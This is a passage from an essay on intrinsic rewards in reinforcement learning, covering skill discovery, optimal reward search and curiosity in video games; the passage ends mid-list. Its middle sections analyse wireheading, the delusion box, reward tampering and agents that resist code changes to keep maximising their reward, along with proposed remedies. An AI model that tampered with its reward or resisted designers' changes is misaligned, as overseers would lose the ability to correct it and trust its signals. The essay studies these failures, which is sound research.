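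The choice of salient events is a bigger problem. The monkey's cry was a change in sound, so it already counted as salient, and the agent received intrinsic reward for the same event that would later earn extrinsic reward. If the task had been to push the red block into a corner, the agent would have had no skill for it. Singh and colleagues intended the events to be independent of any specific task, and changes in light and sound are a reasonable choice, given that Kish's animals learned a response just to make a light come on. Barto and colleagues admitted in their companion paper on the playroom that surprise at such events can't explain much of what makes exploration and manipulation interesting.

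### Choosing goals without a list of events

In 2006, Bonarini, Lazaric and Restelli's *Learning Reusable Skills through Self-Motivation* tested a program called SMILe that identified which states were worth reaching without being given a list. It repeated three phases. In the first, called babbling, a simulated robot chose at random among its actions and existing skills, and the program estimated how likely each state was to lead to each of the others. The program then gave every state an interest score and made the highest-scoring state a goal. Finally, the robot learned an option for reaching that goal, which it could use in the next round of babbling.

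The interest of a state s began with

ρ(s) = (1 − p_in) − p_in(1 − p_out),

where p_in is the average probability of arriving in s from another state in one random step, and p_out is the probability of leaving it. If p_in is 0.05 and p_out is 0.9, ρ is 0.945. If p_in is 0.5 and p_out is 0.2, ρ is only 0.1. States score highly if random behaviour seldom reaches them or quickly leaves them. The reasoning was that complex tasks often pass through such states, and that an agent is unlikely to get there without a skill. The program then added a share of the interest of the states that could follow, so that a state leading to interesting places also scored well.

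The robot's environment had two rooms joined by a door, one panel for the light, another for the door, and a charger. The robot practised for 2,100 episodes without extrinsic reward and learned six skills. Bonarini and colleagues then set it five tasks in a row, changing the reward every 1,000 episodes. The comparison robot used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. It had only the elementary actions and adapted its old estimates to each new task.

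SMILe used almost 250,000 steps for practice, while the comparison robot, which used Q-learning, had no practice. Even so, SMILe had used fewer steps in total by the end of the first task. By the end of the fifth, the Q-learning robot had used almost twice as many steps as SMILe. These figures are averages over ten runs, and Bonarini and colleagues called the work preliminary.

In the corridor example, broad practice did not become worthwhile until the sixth or seventh goal. It became worthwhile sooner in this experiment, probably because the first task was hard. The robot had to reach the charger, which seems to have been on the far side of the door, and a learner with only basic moves would take a long time to find it. Broad practice is easier to justify when even one later task would be very slow to learn from scratch.

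This experiment is better evidence for transfer to a new reward than the playroom, because it separated practice from the tasks, included several tasks and counted all the steps. But all five tasks began with charging. A robot that had saved its solution to the first task as a skill would have already learned most of what the other four required, and it would have learned that skill from extrinsic reward. Bonarini and colleagues did not include such a robot. They also used the same rooms throughout and left it to future research to test environments that work differently.

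### Searching for the best reward

SMILe still depended on a formula that somebody had to write. In 2009 and 2010, Singh, Lewis and Barto, later joined by Jonathan Sorg, asked which reward a designer should give an agent when the designer's own goal is something else. Evolution is similar in that it selects only for reproduction, yet animals find other things rewarding. Their answer leads to the main conceptual objection to treating intrinsic reward as a special kind of reward.

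*Intrinsically Motivated Machines* sets out the framework. A fitness function F scores an agent's whole life, and a reward function r is what the agent learns from during that life. The optimal reward function is

r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h) over environments E,

where h is the history of an agent that learns in E using r. Nothing requires r to equal F. A reward for play would be optimal if agents that learned from it ended up with higher fitness than agents that learned from fitness directly.

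The experiment used a 6 × 6 grid with barriers and a box in two of the four corners, which makes six possible environments. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened a box, it stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat at once or the food escaped. An open box then closed again with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness was the number of meals. The experimenters tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the state of the boxes and on whether the agent was hungry, but not on its location.

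The search ran twice. In one condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so no reward function could raise fitness during that time. These were the best reward functions.

| Situation | Food throughout | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
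| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Eating brought the highest reward, but a hungry agent also got a higher reward when it opened a box. In the second condition, this made the agent play with empty boxes for 10,000 steps. It learned where they were and how to open them, so it was ready when the food arrived. Over its whole life, it achieved higher fitness than an agent with the best reward function that depended only on eating.

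Agents with the best reward function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more often but produced fewer meals, because the agent opened boxes without stopping to eat. The search therefore had to balance play against eating, the conflict that Barto and Şimşek warned about.

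A reward based only on eating could also encourage exploration. The best one gave a small penalty for every hungry step. The agent's estimates started near zero, so actions it had tried soon looked worse than untried ones, and it explored efficiently. A reward of zero for hungry steps did much worse. The comparison between play and food was therefore reasonably fair, and the difference between the two food-based rewards shows that poor exploration can come from how an engineer scales an extrinsic reward.

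### What selection does to the claim

*Intrinsically Motivated Machines* concludes that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum. Both exist because they raise fitness over some range of environments. People call a reward extrinsic when its connection to fitness is short and direct, as with eating, and intrinsic when the connection is long and uncertain, as with play. Barto compares the two to applied and basic research, which can be hard to tell apart by watching researchers work.

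On this view, an intrinsic reward generalises because it was selected across many environments. Opening boxes was worth rewarding because food came from boxes in all six arrangements, but going to the top-left corner was not, because that corner often had no box. The reward reflected what stayed the same across environments, and the agent learned the rest during its own life. Barto expects evolution to work the same way, so animals would evolve to enjoy approaching a particular place only if it had provided food for many generations.

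This weakens the argument's claim that an intrinsic reward refers to no task. A reward for opening boxes specifies no task, but it was selected by counting meals. If the food were on the floor instead of in boxes, the same reward would waste the agent's time. The experiment did not test such a change, because the search and the reported results used the same six environments. It therefore supports the idea that selection produces useful intrinsic rewards, but not that those rewards work in other environments.

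Barto points out that novelty and surprise depend on the agent's own memory and predictions, which it carries into every environment. He suggests that this is why the usual examples of intrinsic reward depend so heavily on what is inside the animal. A curiosity reward for improving predictions could be useful in so many environments that it is hardly limited by the ones in which it was selected. But Barto also doubts that any one principle accounts for all intrinsic motivation, because the best reward depends on the tasks the agent has to do well.

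The continuum also relies on a broad meaning of "intrinsic". The reward for opening a box is a fixed function of the boxes and the agent's hunger, so it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned and doesn't fade. Under the narrower definition introduced with the corridor robot, it would not count as intrinsic. The box experiment doesn't rule out a distinction between fixed rewards and rewards that depend on learning, but it does make it hard to attribute any transfer that follows to that distinction, because a fixed reward can also produce useful play if somebody has selected it for that purpose.

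### Rewards that carried over when policies did not

Trying thousands of reward functions one by one is practical only in tiny worlds. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* replaced this search with gradual adjustment of a neural network, which computed the reward from everything that had happened in an agent's life. The agent adjusted its policy using that reward alone. The program then adjusted the network so that future agents would collect more extrinsic reward over their whole lives.

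In one environment, an agent searched four rooms for an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 episodes. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then favoured going back to it. A bonus for rarely visited states kept drawing the agent away even after it had found the goal. Another environment had three objects, two of which swapped values every 250 episodes. Shortly before each swap, the learned reward began to discourage the agent from choosing the object it currently favoured, so the agent adapted faster. Like curiosity, these rewards depended on experience, but they also reflected facts about the tasks, namely that the first had only one goal and that the values in the second would change on schedule.

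*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* then tested the rewards on new kinds of agent in a room with three objects of uncertain value. Some agents had reversed controls, so that "left" moved them right and "up" moved them down. Some had four extra diagonal moves, and some learned by Q-learning, although the network had been trained with a different method. The learned reward was useful to all of them because it depended on what happened in the room, not on which action had caused it.

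The comparison methods were MAML and RL², which train a policy on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. They did poorly when the controls were reversed, because their policies still relied on the old meanings of the actions. Reversing the controls was the only one of the three changes that allowed a comparison, because a trained policy cannot use additional actions or a different learning algorithm.

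When nothing about the agent changed, RL² did better than the learned reward, because it started with a policy for navigating, while an agent with the learned reward started from random behaviour. A policy specifies how to act, so it is useful immediately, but only to an agent with the same controls. Agents with different controls can still use a learned reward, because it specifies what to aim for, but they must first learn how to act on it.

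The settings listed for the four rooms also imply that training took about half a billion steps of experience, compared with at most 20,000 in one agent's life. All of that experience served to increase extrinsic reward on a family of tasks, and the tests with new agents stayed within such a family. The result therefore fits the selection account better than the idea that rewards transfer because they aren't tied to any task.

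## 2011 to 2022: whether a curious agent would seize its own reward

Every agent described so far had to act on its surroundings to earn a reward. The playroom agent could not reach its reward signal directly, so it earned its reward for surprise only when a light or sound really changed. A more capable agent might find a way to reach the signal, and in 2011 two theorists asked what it would do then. They concluded that the answer depends on what the agent is rewarded for, and that two agents whose rewards are not tied to a task can behave in opposite ways.

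### From a rat's wire to a delusion box

Wireheading takes its name from a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner ran a wire into the reward centre of a rat's brain and let the rat send current through it by pushing a bar. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes later experiments in which rats chose the current over food to the point of starvation. Eating is normally rewarding because it keeps a rat alive, but the wire supplied the reward without the food.

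In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an equivalent for machines, the delusion box, through which an agent can rewrite its own observations. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary move in the world and a program for the box. If the world sends the observation oₑ, the agent receives

o = d(oₑ),

where d is the program. At first d leaves everything as it is. The corridor robot could replace it with a program that turns every camera image into a picture of a coin.

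Ring and Orseau gave the box to four idealised agents modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an optimal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer can run it, but it finds the best strategy for whatever utility it has, so poor learning can't explain its failures. The four agents differ mainly in their utility, which serves as a reward.

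| Agent | What it gets utility for | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation, between 0 and 1 | Sets that reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, with half the weight for each step of delay | Shows itself the shortest sequence that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Shows itself a sequence it can predict |
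| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments by a set time in the future | Does not use it constantly |

### How sure the reward seeker has to be

At first, the reward seeker does not know that a box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to a box existing, and r the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone.

If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and at least 0 when it doesn't. Its expected reward is therefore at least p. If it behaves honestly, it gets r when the box exists. For the case with no box, Ring and Orseau assume the best possible result for honesty, a reward of 1. The honest agent can then expect at most

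pr + (1 − p) = 1 − p(1 − r).

Using the box is certain to be better once p exceeds this, which gives

p > 1 − p(1 − r)
p(2 − r) > 1
p > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that earns nothing honestly (r = 0) will use the box once it is more than 50% sure that one exists. With r = 0.5 the threshold is about 67%, and with r = 0.9 it is about 91%. These are upper limits, because the assumption about worlds without a box favours honesty. If the agent expected to earn the same r in those worlds, it would use the box once p exceeded r, which lowers the threshold for r = 0.5 from 67% to 50%.

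An agent with a higher average reward needs a higher p before it will seize its own reward, but no average below 1 rules this out. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) argues that exploring can bring p as close to 1 as the agent needs.

The goal seeker may need much less confidence that the box exists. Suppose reaching its goal takes 10 steps in the world, while the box could show it convincing evidence of success in 7. Each step of delay halves the utility, so faked success is worth eight times as much as real success, and the agent will use the box if it thinks the chance that one exists is above 1 in 8.

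### Two task-free rewards with opposite results

The prediction seeker and the knowledge seeker both have intrinsic rewards in the sense used here, because neither utility function specifies a task. The prediction seeker still uses the box. It makes fewer mistakes learning that a box exists than learning how the whole world works, and it can then program the box to show something trivial to predict. Real observations would only lead to more errors. The corridor robot would end up looking at one unchanging picture instead of the building around it.

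The knowledge seeker gains nothing from that picture. Its utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h),

where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the environments that fit its history h. Utility rises when an observation rules some of them out. Suppose the agent is considering eight equally likely worlds, each with a box. Whatever program it writes for the box, all eight worlds predict the same result, so none drops out and u stays at −1. If it opens a door that leads to a cupboard in four of the worlds and a staircase in the other four, it rules out four whichever it finds, and u rises to −0.5.

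In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau gave the intuition that an agent can't add new knowledge to its environment, because it already knows what it would be adding. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility with this property.

This is a real advantage over a task reward. It depends on whether the agent can bring about the rewarded event by controlling its own inputs, not on whether the reward includes a task, since the prediction seeker's reward has no task either. Anyone who argues that intrinsic reward is safe therefore has to specify which reward formula they mean.

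Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they could find them. Their statement about the knowledge seeker covers an optimal version that already knows its environment, and they merely expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly. They also say only that the optimal version will not use the box *consistently*, which leaves room for occasional use, such as trying the box to find out what it does.

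The knowledge seeker may still do harm even though it leaves the box alone. In the second half of the paper, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code. A reward seeker with a box can then get unlimited reward for as long as its code survives, and Ring and Orseau argue that, under reasonable conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is survival. The knowledge seeker is different because it learns nothing merely by surviving. But it can't keep learning if something replaces its code, so it too has a reason to prevent changes, presumably including changes its designers want to make.

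### Why noise fooled the 2011 agent

Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, developed the knowledge seeker into an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its whole world optimally. He proved that it eventually does so, but only in deterministic environments, where the same history and action always lead to the same observation. In such environments, anything the agent could not predict must rule out some possibility, which is not guaranteed when observations depend partly on chance.

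Suppose the agent already knows that a coin is fair. The probability of the exact sequence it has seen is 1/2 after one toss, 1/4 after two and 1/8 after three, so the utility −ρ(h) rises from −0.5 to −0.25 to −0.125 although the agent has learned nothing. This is the noisy-TV problem again, and Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever and that one could well call this self-delusion. The original delusion box runs a program whose output the agent can work out, but a box that could also draw random numbers would probably trap this agent as surely as a constant reward of 1 traps the reward seeker.

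Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired the fault by rewarding information gain:

u = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Say the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Tails would settle the matter and earn the whole bit. Heads would only shift the odds to two to one in favour of the two-headed coin, which earns about 0.08 bits. Tails has a probability of 1/4, so the expected reward for a toss is

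0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.08 ≈ 0.31 bits.

Once tails has appeared, the agent knows the coin is fair, so further tosses earn no reward. Schmidhuber had made much the same change twenty years earlier, when he began rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction errors.

Orseau and colleagues show that their agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into traps it can't escape. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. This matters for transfer to a new reward, because an agent that knows what every action would do could plan for a goal it was not given while exploring. However, the result concerns the knowledge of an idealised agent, and does not establish how soon a practical program would gain that knowledge or whether it would have any skills by then.

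In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested approximate versions of these agents in mazes on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile dispensed a reward with a probability of 0.75 per step. When the agents knew the whole layout except for the dispenser's position, agents of the 2011 type stayed at the dispenser once they found it, because its rewards were the only thing they still could not predict. The information-gain agent had nothing more to learn after finding it and wandered at random, so it explored only slightly more of the maze than they did. When the agents were uncertain about every tile, the information-gain agent explored considerably more than the others.

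The reward formula was the same in both conditions, but an agent whose model left only one question open ended its deliberate exploration once it had the answer. This matters for the claim about breadth because how broadly an agent learns depends largely on what its designer allows it to be uncertain about.

### Three routes to wireheading

The delusion box gives an agent control over its inputs, which is only one way of interfering with a reward. An agent could wirehead by:

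- seizing an outside reward channel, as when the corridor robot forges the coin signal;
- feeding itself inputs that trigger an intrinsic reward;
- altering the part of the program that computes the reward.

Writers disagree about which of these to call wireheading. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reserves the word for rewriting the reward function's source code and calls manipulating its inputs "input tampering". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), which studies models that grade their own work, uses the word for any manipulation of the measuring process. The broader use is more convenient here because in all three routes the reward stops measuring what it was supposed to measure.

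Training with only intrinsic reward closes the outside channel, whichever formula the designer chooses.

Whether an agent can gain reward by feeding itself inputs depends on the reward formula. A robot that earns 1/√N for each state would get the full reward of 1 for every new picture it showed itself, without leaving its starting position. A reward for prediction error would favour random pictures, and a reward for correct predictions would favour a blank one. In theory, only information gain prevents this, and Orseau's explanation relies on an agent that knows what its own program will produce. In many practical designs, the predictor is separate from the policy, so the policy could show the predictor one easy pattern after another and collect a reward for the predictor's progress on each. Although each pattern yields a limited reward, as the arithmetic of learning progress showed, the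 policy would never run out of new patterns.

No formula for intrinsic reward prevents an agent from altering the calculation. If a robot is rewarded for the number of bits it has just learned, and it can write to the memory that holds that number, it can change the number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which keeps its reward always at the maximum. The example applies whether the original reward was intrinsic or for a task.

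Even an agent that could alter its own reward might have no reason to. Ring and Orseau's agents judge every possible future by the utility function they have now, so a knowledge-seeking agent would see that it learns less in a future where its counter is false. A program that learns from whatever number it receives doesn't make this judgment, so the altered number would reward it as the wire rewarded the rat.

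### What returns with a task reward

When designers add a task reward, the agent again has an external reward channel it could seize. How much its curiosity then helps depends on what the box can do, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose the corridor robot's total reward is the sum of its intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Early on, when it works honestly, it gets an average of 0.5 per step from coins and 0.8 from information gain, for a total of 1.3. If using the box means replacing the entire observation, the robot gets 1 from forged coins and learns nothing, so it does better by working honestly. Once it knows the building well, information gain falls to 0.1, and the robot gets only 0.6 from honest work but still gets 1 from the box. The intrinsic reward therefore makes honest work the better choice only while there is plenty to learn.

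It doesn't even do that if the robot can forge the reward separately. Ring and Orseau point out that their reward seeker needs to change only the reward part of each observation and can leave the rest unchanged. A curious robot could do the same, exploring its real surroundings while receiving a constant forged reward of 1 for coins. Its early total would then be 1.8, more than it could get by leaving its observations alone or by forging all of them.

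### Other remedies

Knowledge-seeking offers no way to specify a task, so other researchers looked for utilities that could specify one. *Model-based Utility Functions* objects that knowledge-seeking agents are too specialised, and proposes calculating utility from an agent's learned model of the environment instead of from its raw observations. Such a robot would value coins that it has collected according to its model. Before using the box, it would predict that it was about to see coins that weren't there, and assign them no value.

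Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares this with his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would stop him caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. He accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad one, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, will fail in simpler and more serious ways than wireheading.

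Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, raise a more practical difficulty. Somebody has to write the utility in terms of the agent's internal model, which may be impossible if the model is a neural network that nobody can read. In their alternative, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. It may take an action only if, in every state that could result, the probability of observing each reward matches the probability its beliefs about the true utility give to that reward. A chess program that fixed its sensor at "win" would be certain of observing a win, but its beliefs about chess would give the position a much lower chance of being one. The rule therefore forbids the action, without anyone having to list forbidden actions in advance.

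Everitt and Hutter tested the consistency rule in a toy model where an agent chose among 20 states, some with a distorted reward signal. An ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a distorted state that reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the consistency rule permitted only undistorted states. The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and some distortions can satisfy the rule, so Everitt and Hutter call it a tentative starting point. Either remedy could in principle protect a curious agent when it starts work on a task, which is when it most needs protection.

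### Whether trained agents would look for their reward

All of these arguments assume an agent that maximises something by definition. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that training doesn't usually produce such an agent. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and the resulting policy need not represent reward, let alone pursue it. If the corridor robot has earned its rewards by walking to room 4, training has strengthened that behaviour, but it hasn't strengthened holding a picture in front of the lens unless the robot happened to try that during training.

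Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designs that resemble the brain, takes an intermediate position. He expects such an agent to judge plans by what it has already learned to value rather than by the reward that would follow. It might therefore have some motivation to wirehead without being willing to sacrifice everything else for it. Many people, for example, know that a drug would be intensely pleasurable and still avoid it.

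The rats' behaviour is consistent with this view, because an animal has to feel the current before it can learn to press for it. But if an agent stumbles on a way to tamper during training, it will get a reward, and the same process that strengthened its useful habits will strengthen tampering too. Turner's argument is also weaker for programs that explicitly search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Such a program could choose tampering without ever having tried it, if its model predicted the result correctly.

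Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave trained agents an easy opportunity to tamper. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Besides a reward for the task, they had three "needs", for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. Each need was a number h between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent earned reward for reducing

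D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃².

The total reward over an episode can't exceed the starting value of D, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, because the intermediate values cancel. Designers have often assumed that a limited reward like this isn't worth gaming.

Metoyer then turned an otherwise useless action into a button that reset all three needs to zero. The agent learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In another task with a key and a locked door, all 20 runs succeeded without the button and none of 20 succeeded with it. A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored success in every run of the first task, but with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

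An agent that maximised its reward would not have failed in this way. One that never finished the task could earn at most 0.75, while one that pressed the button once or twice and then finished could earn at least 1.46 in every layout that Metoyer checked. The trained agents did neither very well, and their actions stayed close to random. One likely reason is that pressing the button leaves no need to relieve, so picking up the key no longer brings a reward that would guide the agent towards the door. That can't be the whole explanation, because in one comparison 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, but only 1 of 20 succeeded with the needs and the button added.

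These results support Turner's description of training more than his reassuring conclusion. The agents were not maximising reward, yet a chance to tamper with it still ruined their learning. The experiment is a limited test of curiosity because only the need for new views is strictly intrinsic, while the other two needs rewarded steps towards the task. Tampering also took only one button press, which an agent early in training would make by accident, whereas tampering with a real robot's sensors might take a long sequence of deliberate steps.

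Turner's objection also applies to the knowledge seeker. If training on a task reward doesn't reliably produce an agent that pursues reward, training on information gain doesn't reliably produce one that pursues knowledge. In that case, Ring and Orseau's reason for expecting the knowledge seeker to leave the box alone no longer applies. Its behaviour would depend on the habits it learned and on whether it encountered the box while learning them. Curiosity makes it more likely to encounter the box, because an agent rewarded for new observations will tend to try a button it has never pressed.

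## 2017 to 2021: curious agents in video games and simulated bodies

The playroom and the box experiment were small enough for a program to list every state. A video game gives the agent a stream of images that almost never repeat exactly. A bonus of 1/√N is useless there unless it is modified, because the visit count N is 1 nearly everywhere. By 2017 researchers were training neural networks to play games directly from the screen, and they needed forms of curiosity that worked with images. They also began to test whether a curious agent's skills were useful in places it had never seen, which earlier experiments had mostly not done.

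### Curiosity about what the agent can influence

The simplest way to make an agent curious is to have it predict the next image and reward it for the error. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) explains why this fails, using the example of an agent watching leaves in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will move, so the error stays high and it keeps watching, although the leaves make no difference to it. In the paper's solution, called the intrinsic curiosity module, the agent instead predicts a summary of the image that keeps what its actions can influence and leaves out the rest.

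1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each image s into a list of 288 numbers called features, written φ(s).
2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. The encoder and the inverse model train together on this guess, so the encoder learns features that help with it.
3. A forward model takes the current features and the agent's action, and predicts the features of the next image.
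4. The agent's reward is the forward model's error,

r = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖²,

where s′ is the next image and η sets the size of the reward.

Suppose there are only two features, the robot's position and whether a door is open. The robot is at position 3 and pushes the closed door. The forward model predicts that the door will stay shut, or (3, 0), but it opens, so the actual features are (3, 1). With η = 1, the reward is 0.5. After a few more pushes, the prediction might be (3, 0.9), and the reward falls to 0.005.

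Leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does, so they don't help the inverse model predict the agent's action, and training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. Pathak and colleagues also wanted the features to include things that the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. But an approaching car doesn't help the inverse model either, at least until it hits the agent. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that such features may miss important things outside the agent's immediate control.

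Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms, and its only extrinsic reward was 1 for reaching it. From 270 steps away, the curious agent learned to reach the vest in every run, while an agent without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two-thirds of the runs and the other agent in none. Replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers did not help, so the benefit did not come simply from having an extra reward.

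They then replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The curious agent still got a perfect score from 270 steps away. A version that predicted raw pixels did badly, although it had solved the same task without the noise.

### New levels and a new map

For the transfer tests, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros with curiosity as its only reward. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to scenes it already knew. It got through about 30% of the level before a pit stopped it. Jumping the pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that has never made the jump has no sign that anything lies beyond it.

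The experimenters then moved this agent to the next two levels and compared it with agents trained only on those levels, also using curiosity alone. The table gives the average distance they covered.

| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 400 | 12 |
| New level only, 3.5 million (Level 2) or 5 million (Level 3) | 456 | 42 |

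The best evidence for transfer comes from Level 3. An agent that had never seen this level, and had trained for 1.5 million iterations on Level 1, went more than seven times as far as an agent that had trained on Level 3 for 5 million iterations.

On Level 2 the same policy hardly moved. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to the scenery, which is dark on Level 2 but bright on the other two levels. If so, the agent had learned to run and jump only in scenes that looked like the ones it practised in. With further training it recovered, reaching an average of 466. A second agent, which had trained on Level 2 for longer than the first had trained on both levels, averaged 456. Pathak and colleagues count this as an advantage for the first agent, but the difference is much smaller than the standard errors of 38 and 33. Somewhat better evidence is that the first agent covered more than 600 units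 in 43% of attempts, compared with 28% for the second.

Further training on Level 3 reduced the agent's distance from 319 to 98. The agent kept reaching a point it could not pass, and everything before that point had become familiar. With almost no curiosity reward left, its policy slowly deteriorated. A fading reward can therefore damage a skill that an agent already has, even when the agent is not learning a new task.

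In VizDoom, an agent trained on one map with curiosity as its only reward, then learned to find a vest on another map with different rooms and wall textures. It learned faster and reached a higher score than a curious agent that trained only on the second map. This was a demanding test of transfer because both the reward and the environment changed.

But every agent in these transfer comparisons was curious. None practised on Level 1 for points, or on the first map for finding a vest. The experiments are good evidence that skills learned from curiosity can transfer, but not that they transfer better than skills learned from extrinsic reward. Pathak and colleagues suggest that Level 1 helped because it is a safer place to learn to move and jump. An agent rewarded for running to the right on Level 1 might have got the same benefit.

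### Fifty-four environments without a score

Burda and colleagues ran curious agents with no extrinsic reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros, two tasks with simulated bodies, two-player Pong and two versions of a maze. They also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it can reveal the task. For example, in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score.

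The agents often scored points anyway. With features from an inverse model, they beat a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, each hit makes the pattern of bricks more complicated and harder to predict, so an agent that seeks prediction errors keeps hitting bricks. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies became so long that they broke the program running the game. The agent discovered 11 levels of Mario when 2,048 copies of the game ran in parallel.

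Random play is a low bar, but the curious agents could do worse than that in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity does well in so many games because designers build them to lead a player from one new thing to the next. That seems right, so the result may not extend to a warehouse or a kitchen, where no designer has put the novelty where the useful work is.

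The same study compared different features. An encoder with fixed random weights did surprisingly well, and the learned features beat it in only 55% of the Atari games. They differed more on new Mario levels. After practice on the first level, agents with learned features did better on both test levels than agents starting from scratch, whereas agents with random features did so only on the level that looked similar. Burda and colleagues wanted more tests before drawing a firm conclusion. (They describe the third level as the dark one, while Pathak and colleagues say it is the second, so the two sets of results can't be compared level by level. Both found that a change of scenery made transfer harder.)

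All of these agents learned from prediction error, but some transferred better than others. In VizDoom, too, the curious agent that predicted pixels failed on the second map. So at least part of the transfer depends on how an agent represents what it sees. An agent with an extrinsic reward might be able to use the same features.

### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues built an environment to show that noise could trap their agents, which they had not seen happen in the games. It began as a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest room. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a TV and an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning with either kind of features, though some agents eventually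 learned to reach the goal consistently.

This is the noisy-TV problem, the same flaw that the tossed coin exposed in Schmidhuber's first formula. Even a perfect model can't predict the next channel, so the reward for pressing the button never fades.

The inverse model had protected the VizDoom agent from white noise, but it did not protect this one, probably because this agent caused the changes on the TV. A new picture is evidence that the agent pressed the button, so it helps the inverse model infer the agent's action, and the encoder learns to represent the screen. The features may therefore include noise that the agent causes, even though they leave out noise it can't influence.

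Watching the TV is reward hacking, because the agent's reward goes up while it learns nothing. Whether it is also wireheading depends on what the agent interferes with. A robot that holds a picture of a coin in front of its lens makes its coin detector wrong. With the TV, the camera correctly shows what is in the maze, the agent can't predict the next channel, and the program measures that prediction error correctly. The mistake is the designer's assumption that a large prediction error means there is something to learn. The noisy TV is therefore better classed as reward hacking without tampering, although a TV that the agent controls comes close to a delusion box that draws random numbers.

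Protecting the sensors and the reward code could stop a robot from forging coins, but it would not solve the TV problem, which requires a different reward formula, such as the information gain used by the later knowledge-seeking agents.

### Predicting a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a formula that is much cheaper to compute than information gain. It uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network g trains on the images the agent sees and learns to copy the target's output. The reward for an image x is

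r = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖².

The target always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor can learn to copy it, even though the output has no meaning. The predictor copies well on images similar to those it has trained on and badly on others, so its error is a rough measure of novelty. Burda and colleagues checked this with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit, and its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose.

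They list four possible sources of prediction error:

- too few similar examples;
- chance in whatever the program is trying to predict;
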